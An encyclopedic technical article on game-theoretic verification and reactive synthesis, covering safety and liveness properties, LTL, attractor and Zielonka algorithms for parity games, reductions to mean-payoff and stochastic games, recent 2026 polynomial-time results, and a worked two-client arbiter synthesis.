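# Game-theoretic verification of programs and protocols against adversarial and self-interested participants

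## Programs, environments and strategies: the basic ideas

Game-theoretic verification is a branch of computer science that treats a program or protocol as a player in a game and studies what that player can guarantee. The other players are whatever the program has to deal with, such as its users, its sensors, a network that may lose messages, an attacker, or programs that work for other owners. In the adversarial version, the program is correct if it can meet its requirements whatever the others do. In the equilibrium version, every participant has its own goal, and the system is correct if the requirements hold when all of them pursue those goals. The adversarial version dates from the 1950s, much earlier than the equilibrium version.

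### Reactive systems and their specifications

Most of the programs in question are reactive systems, which interact continuously with their environment and never finish. A program that sorts a list, by contrast, reads its input, produces a result and stops, and only the result matters. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* lists hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers as typical reactive systems. *Infinite Games* (Zimmermann, Klein and Weinert, 2016) uses the example of a car's anti-lock brake, whose controller receives a constant stream of wheel speeds and brakes each wheel selectively so that none of them locks. Since a drive can be arbitrarily long, the controller is modelled as running forever. A run of such a system is an infinite sequence of states, and a specification states precisely which runs are acceptable. The environment is everything that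 determines the system's inputs, which for the brake means the road and the driver.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport drew this distinction in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made it precise. A property P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run in P. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run in P. For example, "two processes never use the printer at the same time" is a safety property. "Every request eventually gets service" is a liveness property, and no finite observation can refute it because the service may still come.

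Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property S and a liveness property L. Let S contain each run whose finite beginnings can all continue into P; this is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain the runs in P and all runs outside S. A run in both S and L must then be in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can continue into it. If a beginning can continue into P, it can continue into L, since L contains P. If it cannot, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L. The split is useful because safety and liveness need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one shows that some measure of the remaining work cannot keep shrinking forever.

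The usual language for specifications is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for programs in 1977. It adds operators about time to ordinary logic: X ("in the next state"), F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). Finkbeiner illustrates them with an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource, such as a communication bus, between two clients. Client 1 requests the bus with the signal r₁, and the arbiter grants it with g₁. The corresponding signals for client 2 are r₂ and g₂.

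| Formula | In words | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬crash | The system never enters a crash state | safety |
| G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂) | The arbiter never grants the bus to both clients at once | safety |
| G (r₁ → F g₁) | After every request by client 1 there is a grant, at once or later | liveness |
| G F ¬g₁ | Client 1 is without the bus infinitely often | liveness |
| ¬g₁ U r₁ | Client 1 makes a request at some point and gets no grant before it | neither, but the intersection of a safety property (no grant before a request) and a liveness property (a request eventually comes) |

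A formula may require less than its writer intended. As Finkbeiner points out, a circuit can satisfy mutual exclusion and answer every request from both clients while ignoring its inputs, by granting the bus to each client in turn forever. The last formula in the table excludes that circuit, but it is too strong because it also requires client 1 to make a request. Requests are inputs, so no arbiter can cause one. A specification is realizable if some system can satisfy it against every environment. Adding the last formula makes the arbiter's specification unrealizable, although many individual runs satisfy it.

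### A buffer as a game

Suppose a buffer holds at most 2 messages. In each round the environment first adds 0, 1 or 2 messages. The program can then remove up to d messages, where d is a fixed limit on its speed. If an addition would bring the content above 2, the buffer overflows, and nothing the program does later can undo the overflow. The specification is G ¬overflow. We want to know for which values of d and which initial contents the program can prevent an overflow forever, whatever the environment adds.

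These rules define a graph with seven positions. In E₀, E₁ and E₂, the buffer contains 0, 1 or 2 messages respectively and the environment moves next. P₀, P₁ and P₂ have the same buffer contents, but the program moves next. The seventh position is the overflow. From E₁, the environment can go to P₁, P₂ or the overflow. From P₂, the program can go to E₂, to E₁ if d is at least 1, and to E₀ if d is at least 2. The overflow position leads only back to itself.

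Zimmermann and colleagues define the general notions in the same way. A game graph has a finite set of positions, each owned by one of two players, and edges between positions, with at least one edge out of every position. The player who owns the current position chooses which edge to follow. The resulting infinite path is called a play, and a winning condition specifies which plays the first player wins. The second player wins all the others, so the game is zero-sum.

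A strategy for a player is a function that assigns a legal next position to every finite path ending in one of that player's positions, so a choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. A strategy is winning from a position v if the player wins every play that starts in v and follows the strategy. A player's winning region is the set of positions from which that player has a winning strategy. One play that satisfies the specification does not show that the program has a winning strategy. With d = 1, for example, the environment may add one message per round and the program remove it, giving the path E₀, P₁, E₀, P₁ and so on. This path satisfies the specification, but the environment could have added two messages.

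### Three questions about correctness

Suppose we already have a program for the buffer, for example one that always removes as many messages as it can. Together with a description of all possible inputs, the program forms a closed system. Model checking means determining whether every run of this system satisfies the specification φ. *Rational Verification*, by Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues, expresses this condition in terms of sets, requiring the runs that the program can produce to be a subset of the runs that satisfy φ. If some run violates φ, most practical model checkers return such a run.

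The question changes when the program's own moves are still open. Muskalla (2019), in *Games with perfect information*, explains the difference by counting kinds of choice: verification of a finished program involves at most one kind, while the construction of a program involves two, those that the designer controls and those that nobody on the designer's side controls. To require φ of every run would then count against the program moves that it never has to make. To require φ of some run would let the program rely on help from the environment. What one wants is a fixed rule for the program that works against all behaviours of the environment:

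∃σ ∀τ: ρ(σ, τ) satisfies φ,

where σ ranges over the program's strategies, τ over the environment's, and ρ(σ, τ) is the run that the two produce together. Nobody need believe that a network or a road surface is malicious. The opponent stands for the worst case, and Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, describes a winning strategy against it as a formal blueprint for a real controller.

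The worst case is a poor description of self-interested participants. Abate and colleagues give the example of eBay auctions, which have deadlines and in which many bidders wait until the last possible moment to bid. A model that lists only the possible bids includes this behaviour among countless others, but doesn't show that bidders will choose it. The third question therefore gives every component i a goal γᵢ, which may itself be an LTL formula, and asks about Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. With goals of this form, this means that no player whose goal fails could have achieved it by switching to another strategy while the rest kept theirs.

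A game may have several equilibria, or none, so the third question splits into whether φ holds in some equilibrium and whether it holds in all of them. The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. In Muskalla's version, two prisoners serve 2 years each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one serves 1 year and the other 4, and if both confess, both serve 4. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium, since either prisoner would serve a year less by confessing. Mutual confession is an equilibrium, and with these numbers so is a one-sided confession, because the silent prisoner serves 4 years either way. So "both serve 4 years" holds in some equilibria but not all, while "at least one of them serves 4 years" holds in every equilibrium, though not in every outcome.

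Changing the question makes a large difference in the buffer game. Suppose a sender chooses the additions, its goal is for every message it sends to reach the program, and an overflow destroys a message. The sender can always achieve this goal by sending nothing, so in every equilibrium it does achieve it and the buffer never overflows. This is true even for d = 0, when the program removes nothing. The guarantee depends entirely on the sender having the goal that the model assigns to it, and gives no protection against a sender that aims to make the buffer overflow.

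### When somebody must be able to win

The two players of a zero-sum game cannot both have a winning strategy from the same position, because if they played these strategies against each other, both would win the same play. A game is determined if from every position one of the players has a winning strategy. Some games are not determined. In matching pennies, both players show a coin at the same moment, and one wins if the sides agree, the other if they differ. *From local to global determinacy in concurrent graph games* (2021) uses this game as the standard example in which neither player has a winning strategy. Turn-based games can also fail to be determined, because plays are infinite. Bojańczyk notes that with the axiom of choice one can construct strange turn-based games in which neither player can force a win.

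Games that come from program specifications are determined, meaning that one of the two players has a winning strategy. *The Church Synthesis Problem with Parameters* (2007) derives this from a theorem of Donald Martin, which covers all games whose winning condition is a Borel set. Borel sets are a very large class, built up step by step from simple sets, and LTL conditions are well inside it. Determinacy is useful in verification because, when the program has no winning strategy, the environment has one, and a tool can show that strategy to the designer to explain what is wrong.

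Determinacy also connects the adversarial question with the equilibrium question. If the program's goal is φ, the environment's goal is ¬φ, and the game is determined, then the program has a winning strategy exactly when φ holds in all Nash equilibria. If the program has a winning strategy, no pair of strategies under which φ fails is an equilibrium, because the program could switch to its winning strategy. If it has none, the environment has a winning strategy, and any pair in which the environment uses it is an equilibrium in which φ fails. Abate and colleagues state this equivalence for players who choose simultaneously, where it needs an extra condition. Matching pennies, for example, has no equilibrium in strategies without randomness, so every specification holds vacuously in all of its equilibria, although neither player can force a win.

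### From Church's problem to strategic components

The subject began with a question about circuits. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method that takes a requirement on the inputs and outputs of a circuit and either finds a circuit that satisfies it or determines that there is none. Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a circuit that answers each input bit with an output bit under three requirements:

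- it must answer every 1 with a 1;
- among any three consecutive outputs there must be at least one 1;
- if the input contains infinitely many 0s, so must the output.

A circuit that always outputs 1 satisfies the first two conditions but violates the third. To satisfy all three, a circuit can output 0 when the input is 0 and the last two outputs were not both 0, and output 1 otherwise. Three states are enough, since the circuit only has to remember whether its most recent outputs include zero, one or two 0s in a row.

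Robert McNaughton first observed that Church's problem is a game between the circuit and its inputs, and J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it in 1969. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (Drucker and Rabinovich, 2025) divides the solution into four steps: translate the logical formula into a deterministic automaton, turn the automaton into a game on a finite graph, compute the winner and a winning strategy, and construct a machine from that strategy. In game terms, Büchi and Landweber proved that if a game is played on a finite graph and a finite automaton can check its winning condition, then the game is determined, the winner needs only finite memory, and an algorithm can compute the winning strategy. Drucker and Rabinovich point out that Church had not limited the question to finite-state machines; the field narrowed it after 1969.

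Büchi and Landweber's solution was far from usable. Its specifications were formulas of monadic second-order logic, which can quantify over arbitrary sets of moments in time, and the size of the automaton grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials in the length of the formula. Larry Stockmeyer wrote in 1974 that any attempt to find an efficient algorithm was "foredoomed". Formulas of Pnueli's temporal logic took much less computation to translate, and model checking followed in 1981. As Piterman (2022) recounts in *Reactive Synthesis*, Emerson and Clarke and Manna and Wolper made the first attempts to construct programs from temporal logic, but they left out the adversary and checked only whether a formula is satisfiable, that is, whether any behaviour fulfils it. The formula "Client 1 eventually makes a request" is satisfiable, even though no arbiter can guarantee it.

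Pnueli and Roni Rosner reintroduced the adversary in 1989. They showed that the synthesis problem for LTL is solvable but complete for doubly exponential time, so the worst-case running time grows as 2 to the power of an exponential in the length of the formula. They also showed that the problem becomes undecidable when the system has as few as two independent processes, each with its own inputs.

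Finkbeiner describes a change in what researchers considered a specification to be. They had previously asked whether a component has a winning strategy, or whether a system has a Nash equilibrium, as questions about a specification rather than as part of one. They then began to treat such statements as properties of systems, and designed logics such as alternating-time temporal logic and strategy logic to express them directly. Once each component could have its own strategy and goal, the single hostile environment was only one of several possible cases. Rational verification addresses the others by checking a specification against the equilibria of a system.

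## How to compute who wins a game on a graph

We can determine who wins the buffer game by working backwards from the overflow. The search first collects the positions from which the environment can overflow the buffer in one move. It then repeatedly adds positions from which the environment can force the play into a position already collected, and stops when a round adds nothing new. Algorithms for harder objectives repeat and nest this search.

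### Attractors, and the buffer game solved

Let T be a set of target positions. The attractor of T for player i is the set of positions from which i can force the play to reach T. If i owns a position outside T, it belongs to the attractor when at least one of its edges leads into the attractor. If the opponent owns it, all its edges must lead there. In pseudocode:

```
attractor(i, T):
    A := T;  queue := T
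    for each position v of i's opponent:
        count[v] := number of edges out of v
    while queue is not empty:
        remove a position w from queue
        for each edge v → w with v not in A:
            if i owns v:
                add v to A and to queue;  move[v] := w
            else:
                count[v] := count[v] − 1
                if count[v] = 0: add v to A and to queue
    return A
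```

Each of the opponent's positions has a counter for the number of edges that may still let the opponent escape. Every position enters the queue at most once, so the algorithm looks at each edge at most once and runs in time linear in the size of the graph.

Inside the attractor, player i wins by following the recorded moves, each of which brings the play closer to T. Outside it, i has no edge into the attractor and the opponent always has an edge that stays outside, so the opponent can avoid T forever. One computation therefore solves both the reachability game, where i must reach T, and the safety game, where the opponent must avoid it. Both strategies are memoryless, meaning that each move depends only on the current position.

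In the buffer game, the target is the overflow and player i is the environment. The table groups the additions into rounds, where d is again the number of messages the program can remove in one turn.

| Round | Added when d = 1 | Added when d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the overflow | the overflow |
| 1 | E₁ and E₂, where the environment can add two messages | E₁ and E₂, for the same reason |
| 2 | P₂, because the program can only move to E₁ or E₂ | nothing, because P₀, P₁ and P₂ all have an edge to E₀ |
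| 3 | E₀, where the environment can move to P₂ | |
| 4 | P₀ and P₁, because their edges lead only to E₀ and E₁ | |

With d = 1, the environment wins from every position. Starting from an empty buffer, it adds two messages, the program removes at most one, and the environment adds two more. With d = 2, the program wins from E₀, P₀, P₁ and P₂. Its only winning strategy is to empty the buffer on every turn, because leaving any message behind leads to E₁ or E₂, where the environment wins immediately.

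### Visiting a position again and again

A liveness objective can require more than one backward search. In a Büchi game, one player must visit a set F of positions infinitely often. Suppose the program must keep returning to an empty buffer, so F contains only E₀. A program that meets this objective also avoids overflow, since a play that has overflowed never returns to E₀.

With d = 1, the program's attractor of E₀ consists of E₀, P₀ and P₁. From the other four positions, the environment can keep the play away from E₀ forever, so it wins there. It also wins from any position where it can force the play into one of those four. It can do this from E₀ by moving to P₂, and once E₀ is lost, so are P₀ and P₁. The environment therefore wins from every position, because the program can't keep returning to the empty buffer.

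The general algorithm repeats these two steps. It computes the player's attractor A of the part of F that is still in the graph. The positions outside A are lost for the player, so the algorithm computes the opponent's attractor of them and deletes the result. When A covers the whole remaining graph, the player wins from every position in it by forcing a visit to F, taking any remaining edge and forcing the next visit. Each round before the last deletes at least one position, so the running time on a graph with n positions and m edges is at most proportional to n·m. For d = 2, the first round deletes E₁, E₂ and the overflow. In the second round, the program can force a visit to E₀ from all four remaining positions.

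### Parity games

In a parity game, every position has a number, its priority. Player Even wins a play if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and player Odd wins otherwise. In verification, Even is usually the program and Odd the environment. A Büchi game is a parity game with priority 2 on the positions in F and 1 elsewhere. Three priorities can express a conditional promise such as "if there are infinitely many requests, there are infinitely many grants". Grants get priority 2, requests 1 and all other positions 0. If there are infinitely many grants, the highest recurring priority is 2 and Even wins, regardless of the number of requests. If both grants and requests eventually stop, the highest recurring priority is 0 and Even also wins.

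Parity games are the standard form for verification because automata can turn any LTL specification into one. As *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) explains, every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic parity automaton, a finite machine that reads the run and whose states have priorities. The product of the game graph and this automaton is a parity game whose positions are pairs of a graph position and an automaton state.

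The product also gives the program memory. Suppose a program has to visit both x and y infinitely often and chooses between them at a single vertex. A memoryless strategy on the original graph always takes the same edge from that vertex, so it fails. In the product, the automaton's state records which of the two to visit next, so the program can choose differently in each state. A memoryless strategy in the product therefore corresponds to a finite-memory strategy in the original game.

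### Zielonka's recursive algorithm

Wiesław Zielonka's algorithm (1998) solves parity games using only attractors and recursion. G − A denotes the game that remains after deleting the positions in A.

```
solve(G):
    if G is empty: return no winning positions for either player
    p := highest priority in G
    i := Even if p is even, otherwise Odd;  j := the other player
    A := attractor(i, positions with priority p)
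    solve(G − A);  let W be the part that j wins
    if W is empty: return "i wins all of G"
    B := attractor(j, W), computed in G
    solve(G − B)
    return "j wins B and its part of G − B; i wins the rest"
```

The following game has five positions.

| Position | Owner | Priority | Edges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Odd | 4 | b, c |
| b | Even | 1 | a, e |
| c | Even | 3 | d |
| d | Odd | 2 | c, e |
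| e | Even | 2 | e |

Vertex a has the highest priority, 4, so i is Even. Even's attractor of a also contains b, which has an edge to a. The algorithm deletes a and b and solves the game on c, d and e.

The highest priority in this smaller game is 3, at c, so the players change roles. Odd's attractor of c is {c, d}. That leaves e, where the play can only repeat priority 2, so Even wins there. Even's attractor of e is just {e}, because Odd owns d and can move to c instead. The algorithm deletes e and solves the game on c and d, where the play alternates between priorities 3 and 2, so Odd wins. Odd therefore wins the smaller game from c and d, and Even wins it from e.

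Odd's part W is {c, d}. In the full game, Odd's attractor of W also contains a, which has an edge to c. It doesn't contain b, since Even can move from b to e. The last call solves the game on b and e, where Even wins both positions by moving to e. Odd therefore wins a, c and d, and Even wins b and e. Although a has the highest even priority in the game, Even loses by moving there from b, because Odd then moves to c and the play never returns to a.

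To see why the algorithm is correct, suppose first that j wins nothing in G − A. Then i uses its recursive strategy outside A and forces a visit to priority p whenever the play enters A. If the play enters A infinitely often, i wins because p occurs infinitely often and is the highest priority. Otherwise, the play eventually stays outside A, where i's recursive strategy wins. Now suppose that j wins a non-empty set W in G − A. Player i can't leave W for A, because any position of i with an edge into A would belong to A. So j also wins W in the full game, and therefore all of B. Player j has no edge from G − B into B, so wherever i wins in G − B, the same strategy wins in G. Where j wins in G − B, player i may be able to move into B, but j wins there too.

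All of these strategies choose one edge per position, so the proof also shows that memoryless strategies suffice in a finite parity game. The first recursive call has fewer priorities and the second has fewer positions, which limits the running time to roughly n^k for n positions and k distinct priorities. This is acceptable when k is small, as in most specifications people write, but the algorithm takes exponential time on some families of games in which k grows with n.

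### Easy to check, long hard to solve

A memoryless strategy is a short certificate. After we delete the edges that Even's strategy does not use, Even wins from a position exactly when no cycle reachable from it has an odd highest priority, and a graph search can check this quickly. The question "does Even win from v?" is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have certificates checkable in polynomial time. By determinacy, a winning strategy for Odd certifies a negative answer, so the question is also in coNP. If a problem in both classes were NP-complete, NP would equal coNP, which few researchers expect. This gave researchers reason to hope for a polynomial-time algorithm, but for decades nobody found one.

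Cristian Calude and four colleagues came close to polynomial time in 2017, with a running time of about n^(log k + 6). They called it quasipolynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically. They turned the parity game back into a reachability game by adding a small recorder that stores about log n priorities from the play. These are chosen so that when the record is full, the play must contain a cycle whose highest priority is even. If Even can win the parity game, Even can fill the record. The recorder has quasipolynomially many possible contents, so an ordinary attractor computation on the product of game and recorder decides the winner in quasipolynomial time.

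This technique did not extend to mean-payoff games. In these games every edge has a weight, such as the energy a controller uses or the time a client waits. One player tries to maximize the long-run average weight of the play, and the other tries to minimize it. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) collects the basic facts. Both players have memoryless strategies that are optimal from every position. When both use such strategies, the play eventually repeats a cycle forever, and the outcome is the average weight on that cycle. If one player's strategy is fixed, the opponent's best reply can be computed in polynomial time by finding a cycle of smallest or largest average weight. Mean-payoff games are therefore also in NP and coNP. Until 2026, however, the best general algorithms either took time proportional to the size of the weights,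 which can be exponential in the number of digits, or were randomized and took roughly 2^√n steps.

### From parity games to stochastic games

Parity games reduce to mean-payoff games, which reduce to discounted games, which reduce to simple stochastic games. Each reduction takes polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for any of these games gives a fast algorithm for those before it in the chain.

Take a parity game with n positions, and give each edge out of a position with priority p the weight (−n)^p. Even priorities become positive weights and odd ones negative weights. Consider a cycle whose highest priority p is even and at least 1. It contains at least one weight n^p, and each of its at most n − 1 other weights is at least −n^(p−1), so the total is at least

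n^p − (n − 1)·n^(p−1) = n^(p−1) > 0.

A cycle in which every priority is 0 also has a positive total, and by the same calculation a cycle with an odd highest priority has a negative total. So Even wins the parity game exactly when Even can force a positive average. In the five-position example, the edges out of a have weight 625, those out of b −5, those out of c −125, and those out of d and e 25. The cycle through c and d has average −50 and the loop at e has average 25, which agrees with the winners that Zielonka's algorithm found.

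In a discounted game, later weights count for less. The payoff of a play with weights w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on is

(1 − β)(w₀ + βw₁ + β²w₂ + …),

where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. As β approaches 1, this payoff approaches the long-run average. Different cycles with integer weights can't have averages that are arbitrarily close together, so some β below 1 is close enough to determine the mean-payoff values. Uri Zwick and Michael Paterson showed in 1996 that β = 1 − 1/(4n³W) suffices, where W is the largest absolute weight. For the example this is 1 − 1/312,500.

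A simple stochastic game, which Anne Condon introduced, has positions for two players and for chance, and one player tries to maximise the probability of reaching a target. We can turn a discounted game into a simple stochastic game by rescaling all weights to lie between 0 and 1 and adding a chance step after each move. After a move along an edge of weight w, the new game continues with probability β. Otherwise it ends, reaching the target with probability w and a losing dead end with probability 1 − w. The probability of reaching the target then equals the discounted payoff.

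### The algorithms of October and November 2026

The values of a discounted game satisfy one equation for each position. If the maximising player owns position u, the equation is

v(u) = the maximum over edges u → x of (1 − β)·w(u → x) + β·v(x),

and for the minimising player it has a minimum instead. The right-hand sides together form a function f that takes one vector of numbers to another, and the game's values are its fixed point, the vector with f(v) = v. Moreover, f is a contraction: if two vectors differ by at most δ in every coordinate, their images differ by at most βδ. Applying f again and again (value iteration) therefore converges to the values. The number of steps is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − β), however, and games that come from parity games make this exponentially large, because W can be as large as n^k.

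The algorithmic question was how to find the fixed point quickly even though β is so close to 1. Take any vector x, let δ be its largest coordinate distance from the fixed point v, and suppose that v lies above x by exactly δ in coordinate i. Since f(x) differs from v by at most βδ in every coordinate, f(x) is at least v − βδ = x + (1 − β)δ in coordinate i, which is greater than x. Comparing f(x) with x therefore gives the correct direction from x to v in that coordinate. In the other coordinates the comparison may give the wrong direction, and it is not known which coordinate is farthest off.

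Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, search for the fixed point by shrinking a cube that contains it. If the cube has side D, then in each coordinate at least one of the two opposite faces is at least D/2 from the fixed point, so the algorithm can move that face inwards by D/8 and the cube will still contain the point. To choose a face, the algorithm needs only a label that is correct when the fixed point lies very near one of the two. It obtains weak labels by solving two problems with half as many coordinates, and combines many of them by majority vote, a technique from machine learning called boosting. For a contraction gap γ = 1 − β and accuracy ε, the running time is log(1/(γε)) raised to a power of order log² n. This gave the first of two independent quasipolynomial algorithms for simple stochastic games and, through the reductions, for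 mean-payoff games.

The second came from OpenAI, which released 722 manuscripts on the night of 6 October 2026. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that they solve 372 major open problems. An unreleased internal model produced them, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's index of the release. The manuscripts include quasipolynomial algorithms for deterministic and stochastic mean-payoff games. For stochastic games with an input of L bits, the number of steps is 2 to the power of a constant times (log L)². Soleymani and Farina note that OpenAI's algorithms rely on f being monotone, meaning that larger values at the next positions never make the current value smaller, while their own algorithm works for any contraction.

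Soleymani and Farina also pointed out that a polynomial-time method for such fixed points, which was still missing, would give polynomial-time algorithms for simple stochastic games and, by known equivalences, for stochastic parity and mean-payoff games. OpenAI's preprint *Strongly polynomial linear programming* of 24 November 2026 provided the method. Its main result settles a famous question about linear programming, the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Earlier methods ran in weakly polynomial time, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the input, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations does not depend on the number of digits.

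*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) adapts a construction from this preprint to find fixed points of a function f in polynomial time. The construction treats hypotheses about the unknown point as traders in a market. The algorithm proposes a vector of prices, observes in which direction f moves each coordinate, and multiplies each trader's wealth by a factor that depends on how well its hypothesis fits the observed directions. The total wealth can't grow, so the search must eventually succeed. Otherwise, the traders with the true hypothesis would come to hold more wealth than the whole market. The argument works even though the algorithm never identifies which of the observed directions were misleading.

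Together with the reduction that Soleymani and Farina describe, this solves simple stochastic games with any number of chance positions in polynomial time. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) listed a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among that week's major results. Parity and mean-payoff games reduce to simple stochastic games, so they have polynomial-time algorithms as well.

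Lu and colleagues proved that discounted and mean-payoff games without chance have strongly polynomial algorithms. Their algorithm keeps one memoryless strategy for each player. The maximiser's strategy guarantees a lower bound on the value of every position, and the minimiser's guarantees an upper bound. In each round, one fixed-point computation determines which choices to change, and the largest gap between the bounds shrinks by at least half. The gap reaches zero after polynomially many rounds because every possible gap is a combination, with small integer coefficients, of a fixed list of numbers, and all such combinations lie in polynomially many ranges of magnitude. Both strategies are then optimal.

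The strongly polynomial result extends to games with chance positions only if the number of those positions is fixed. Lu and colleagues remove the chance positions one at a time, replacing each with a dead end of unknown value and then computing that value. Each removal roughly squares the running time, so the bound for a game of size N with r chance positions is N to a power of order 2^r.

| Game | Best general algorithm before October 2026 | Since November 2026 |
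|---|---|---|
| Reachability, safety | linear | linear |
| Büchi | polynomial | polynomial |
| Parity | quasipolynomial (2017) | polynomial |
| Mean-payoff | about 2^√n, randomized | polynomial |
| Simple stochastic | about 2^√n, randomized | polynomial |

### Solving games in practice

The new algorithms are far too slow to run. The fixed-point search of Lu and colleagues makes on the order of n^60 queries for n positions, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Its recursion is about log n deep, and each call makes at least 2^19 + 1 queries of its own. With these constants, a single fixed-point computation for a seven-position game like the buffer game takes more than 10^74 queries. The attractor algorithm solves the buffer game by checking at most 15 edges. Later versions may reduce the exponent, as has happened with other polynomial-time algorithms, but for now the results matter to theory and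 don't affect the choice of solver.

Solvers compute attractors for safety specifications and mostly use Zielonka's algorithm or a related one for parity games. Tom van Dijk's solver Oink (2018) implements many of the published algorithms, and in his experiments Zielonka's algorithm and priority promotion, which also builds on attractors, were among the fastest. Quasipolynomial algorithms have usually been slower on such games, despite their better worst-case bound. The games that make Zielonka's algorithm take exponential time are artificial constructions with many priorities, and for specifications that need at most three priorities, its worst case stays near n³. In synthesis from LTL, the size of the game is often a greater obstacle than solving it, because the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

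Strategy improvement is the main alternative, especially for mean-payoff and discounted games. It starts with any memoryless strategy, computes the opponent's best reply, switches to edges that look better against that reply, and repeats until no switch helps. Its worst case is also exponential, but it usually needs few rounds. Smoothed analysis, which asks how an algorithm performs after small random changes to the weights, partly explains why hard cases are rare. As Soleymani and Farina recount, Bruno Loff and Mateusz Skomra first proved that a form of strategy improvement takes polynomial time under smoothed analysis on a restricted class of graphs. Two groups then independently found algorithms with this kind of guarantee for deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games on all graphs.

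A tool also has to produce a winning strategy, since this strategy becomes the controller. Attractor-based algorithms record it as they run. For mean-payoff games, Dorfman and Zwick proved that recovering optimal strategies from the values of all positions is, up to polynomial factors, as hard as solving the game from scratch, even if one player's optimal strategy is also known.

Their smallest example has two positions, a for the minimiser and b for the maximiser, each with a loop of weight 0 and an edge to the other position. If the minimiser stays at a, then moving from b to a is a best reply, with average 0. It is still a bad strategy, because the minimiser can move back to b, and the play then alternates between the two positions at a negative average. The maximiser's only optimal strategy is to stay at b. A best reply to one good opponent may therefore lose to another, so a controller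 built as a best reply to one strategy of the environment would have no guarantee against the others. The algorithm of Lu and colleagues avoids this problem by returning optimal strategies for both players as well as the values.

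## From a temporal-logic specification to a system that satisfies it

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a reactive system from its specification. The user supplies an LTL formula and says which signals are inputs and which are outputs. Most tools then follow the same steps as Büchi and Landweber. They translate the formula into an automaton, usually a deterministic parity automaton, build a game from it, find a winning strategy, and turn that strategy into a circuit or a program.

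### A two-client arbiter, from formula to circuit

The specification of the two-client arbiter from the first section combines mutual exclusion with an answer to every request:

φ = G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂) ∧ G (r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G (r₂ → F g₂).

In each round the environment chooses the requests, and the arbiter then chooses the grants.

An automaton for φ must track which clients are waiting. Six states are enough: an empty queue, client 1 waiting alone, client 2 waiting alone, both waiting with client 1 in front, both waiting with client 2 in front, and an error state that the automaton enters after a double grant and never leaves. A client joins the back of the queue if it makes a request and gets no grant in the same round, and it leaves when it gets a grant. A round has priority 2 if the client at the front gets its grant or if the queue is empty at the end of the round, and priority 1 otherwise. In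 the error state, every round has priority 1. If a client waits forever, some client eventually stays at the front forever, and from then on only priority 1 occurs. Priority 2 therefore occurs infinitely often exactly when the run satisfies φ.

To make this automaton into a game, we split each round into two moves. The environment has 6 positions with 4 possible inputs each, and these lead to 24 positions in which the arbiter chooses among 4 outputs. The priorities are on the edges here, which makes no difference to the algorithms. The arbiter wins from every position outside the error state. One winning strategy is to grant the client at the front, or, if the queue is empty, to grant a new request at once, with client 1 first if both ask. Only three of the queue's states then occur:

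| State | No request | r₁ only | r₂ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | no grant; nobody waits | g₁; nobody waits | g₂; nobody waits | g₁; client 2 waits |
| Client 1 waits | g₁; nobody waits | g₁; nobody waits | g₁; client 2 waits | g₁; client 2 waits |
| Client 2 waits | g₂; nobody waits | g₂; client 1 waits | g₂; nobody waits | g₂; client 1 waits |

Each cell gives the output and the next state. The table is a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its current state and its current input. To build a circuit from it, we encode the states in one-bit memory cells, or latches. With a latch w₁ for "client 1 waits" and a latch w₂ for "client 2 waits", the outputs are

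g₁ = w₁ ∨ (¬w₂ ∧ r₁) and g₂ = w₂ ∨ (¬w₁ ∧ ¬r₁ ∧ r₂),

and the next values of the latches are r₁ ∧ g₂ and r₂ ∧ g₁. A client waits if it made a request in a round in which the other client got the grant.

A tool that looks for the smallest machine will not return this one, because an arbiter that ignores its inputs and alternates between the clients has only two states and needs one latch and one inverter. One state is too few. If both clients made requests in every round, a one-state machine would always answer the same way, and one client would wait forever.

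Size can be measured in ways other than counting states, and Randour argues that which strategies we consider simple depends partly on the choice to represent them as Mealy machines. *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) describes a completion detector whose size varies greatly with the representation. The circuit must raise its output after all 27 clients have reported that they are finished, and then start again. A Mealy machine needs a separate state for every set of clients that may have reported so far, about 134 million in all. In Verilog, a hardware description language, the same behaviour takes a 27-bit register and fewer than twenty lines.

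### Satisfiable but not realizable

Let r be an input and g an output. The formula G (r ↔ X g) requires each output after the first to repeat the previous input, and a system with one latch can do this. Exchanging the two signals gives G (g ↔ X r), which requires each output to equal the next input. This formula is satisfiable, for example by the run in which both signals are always on, but it is not realizable, because the system would have to predict the environment's next input.

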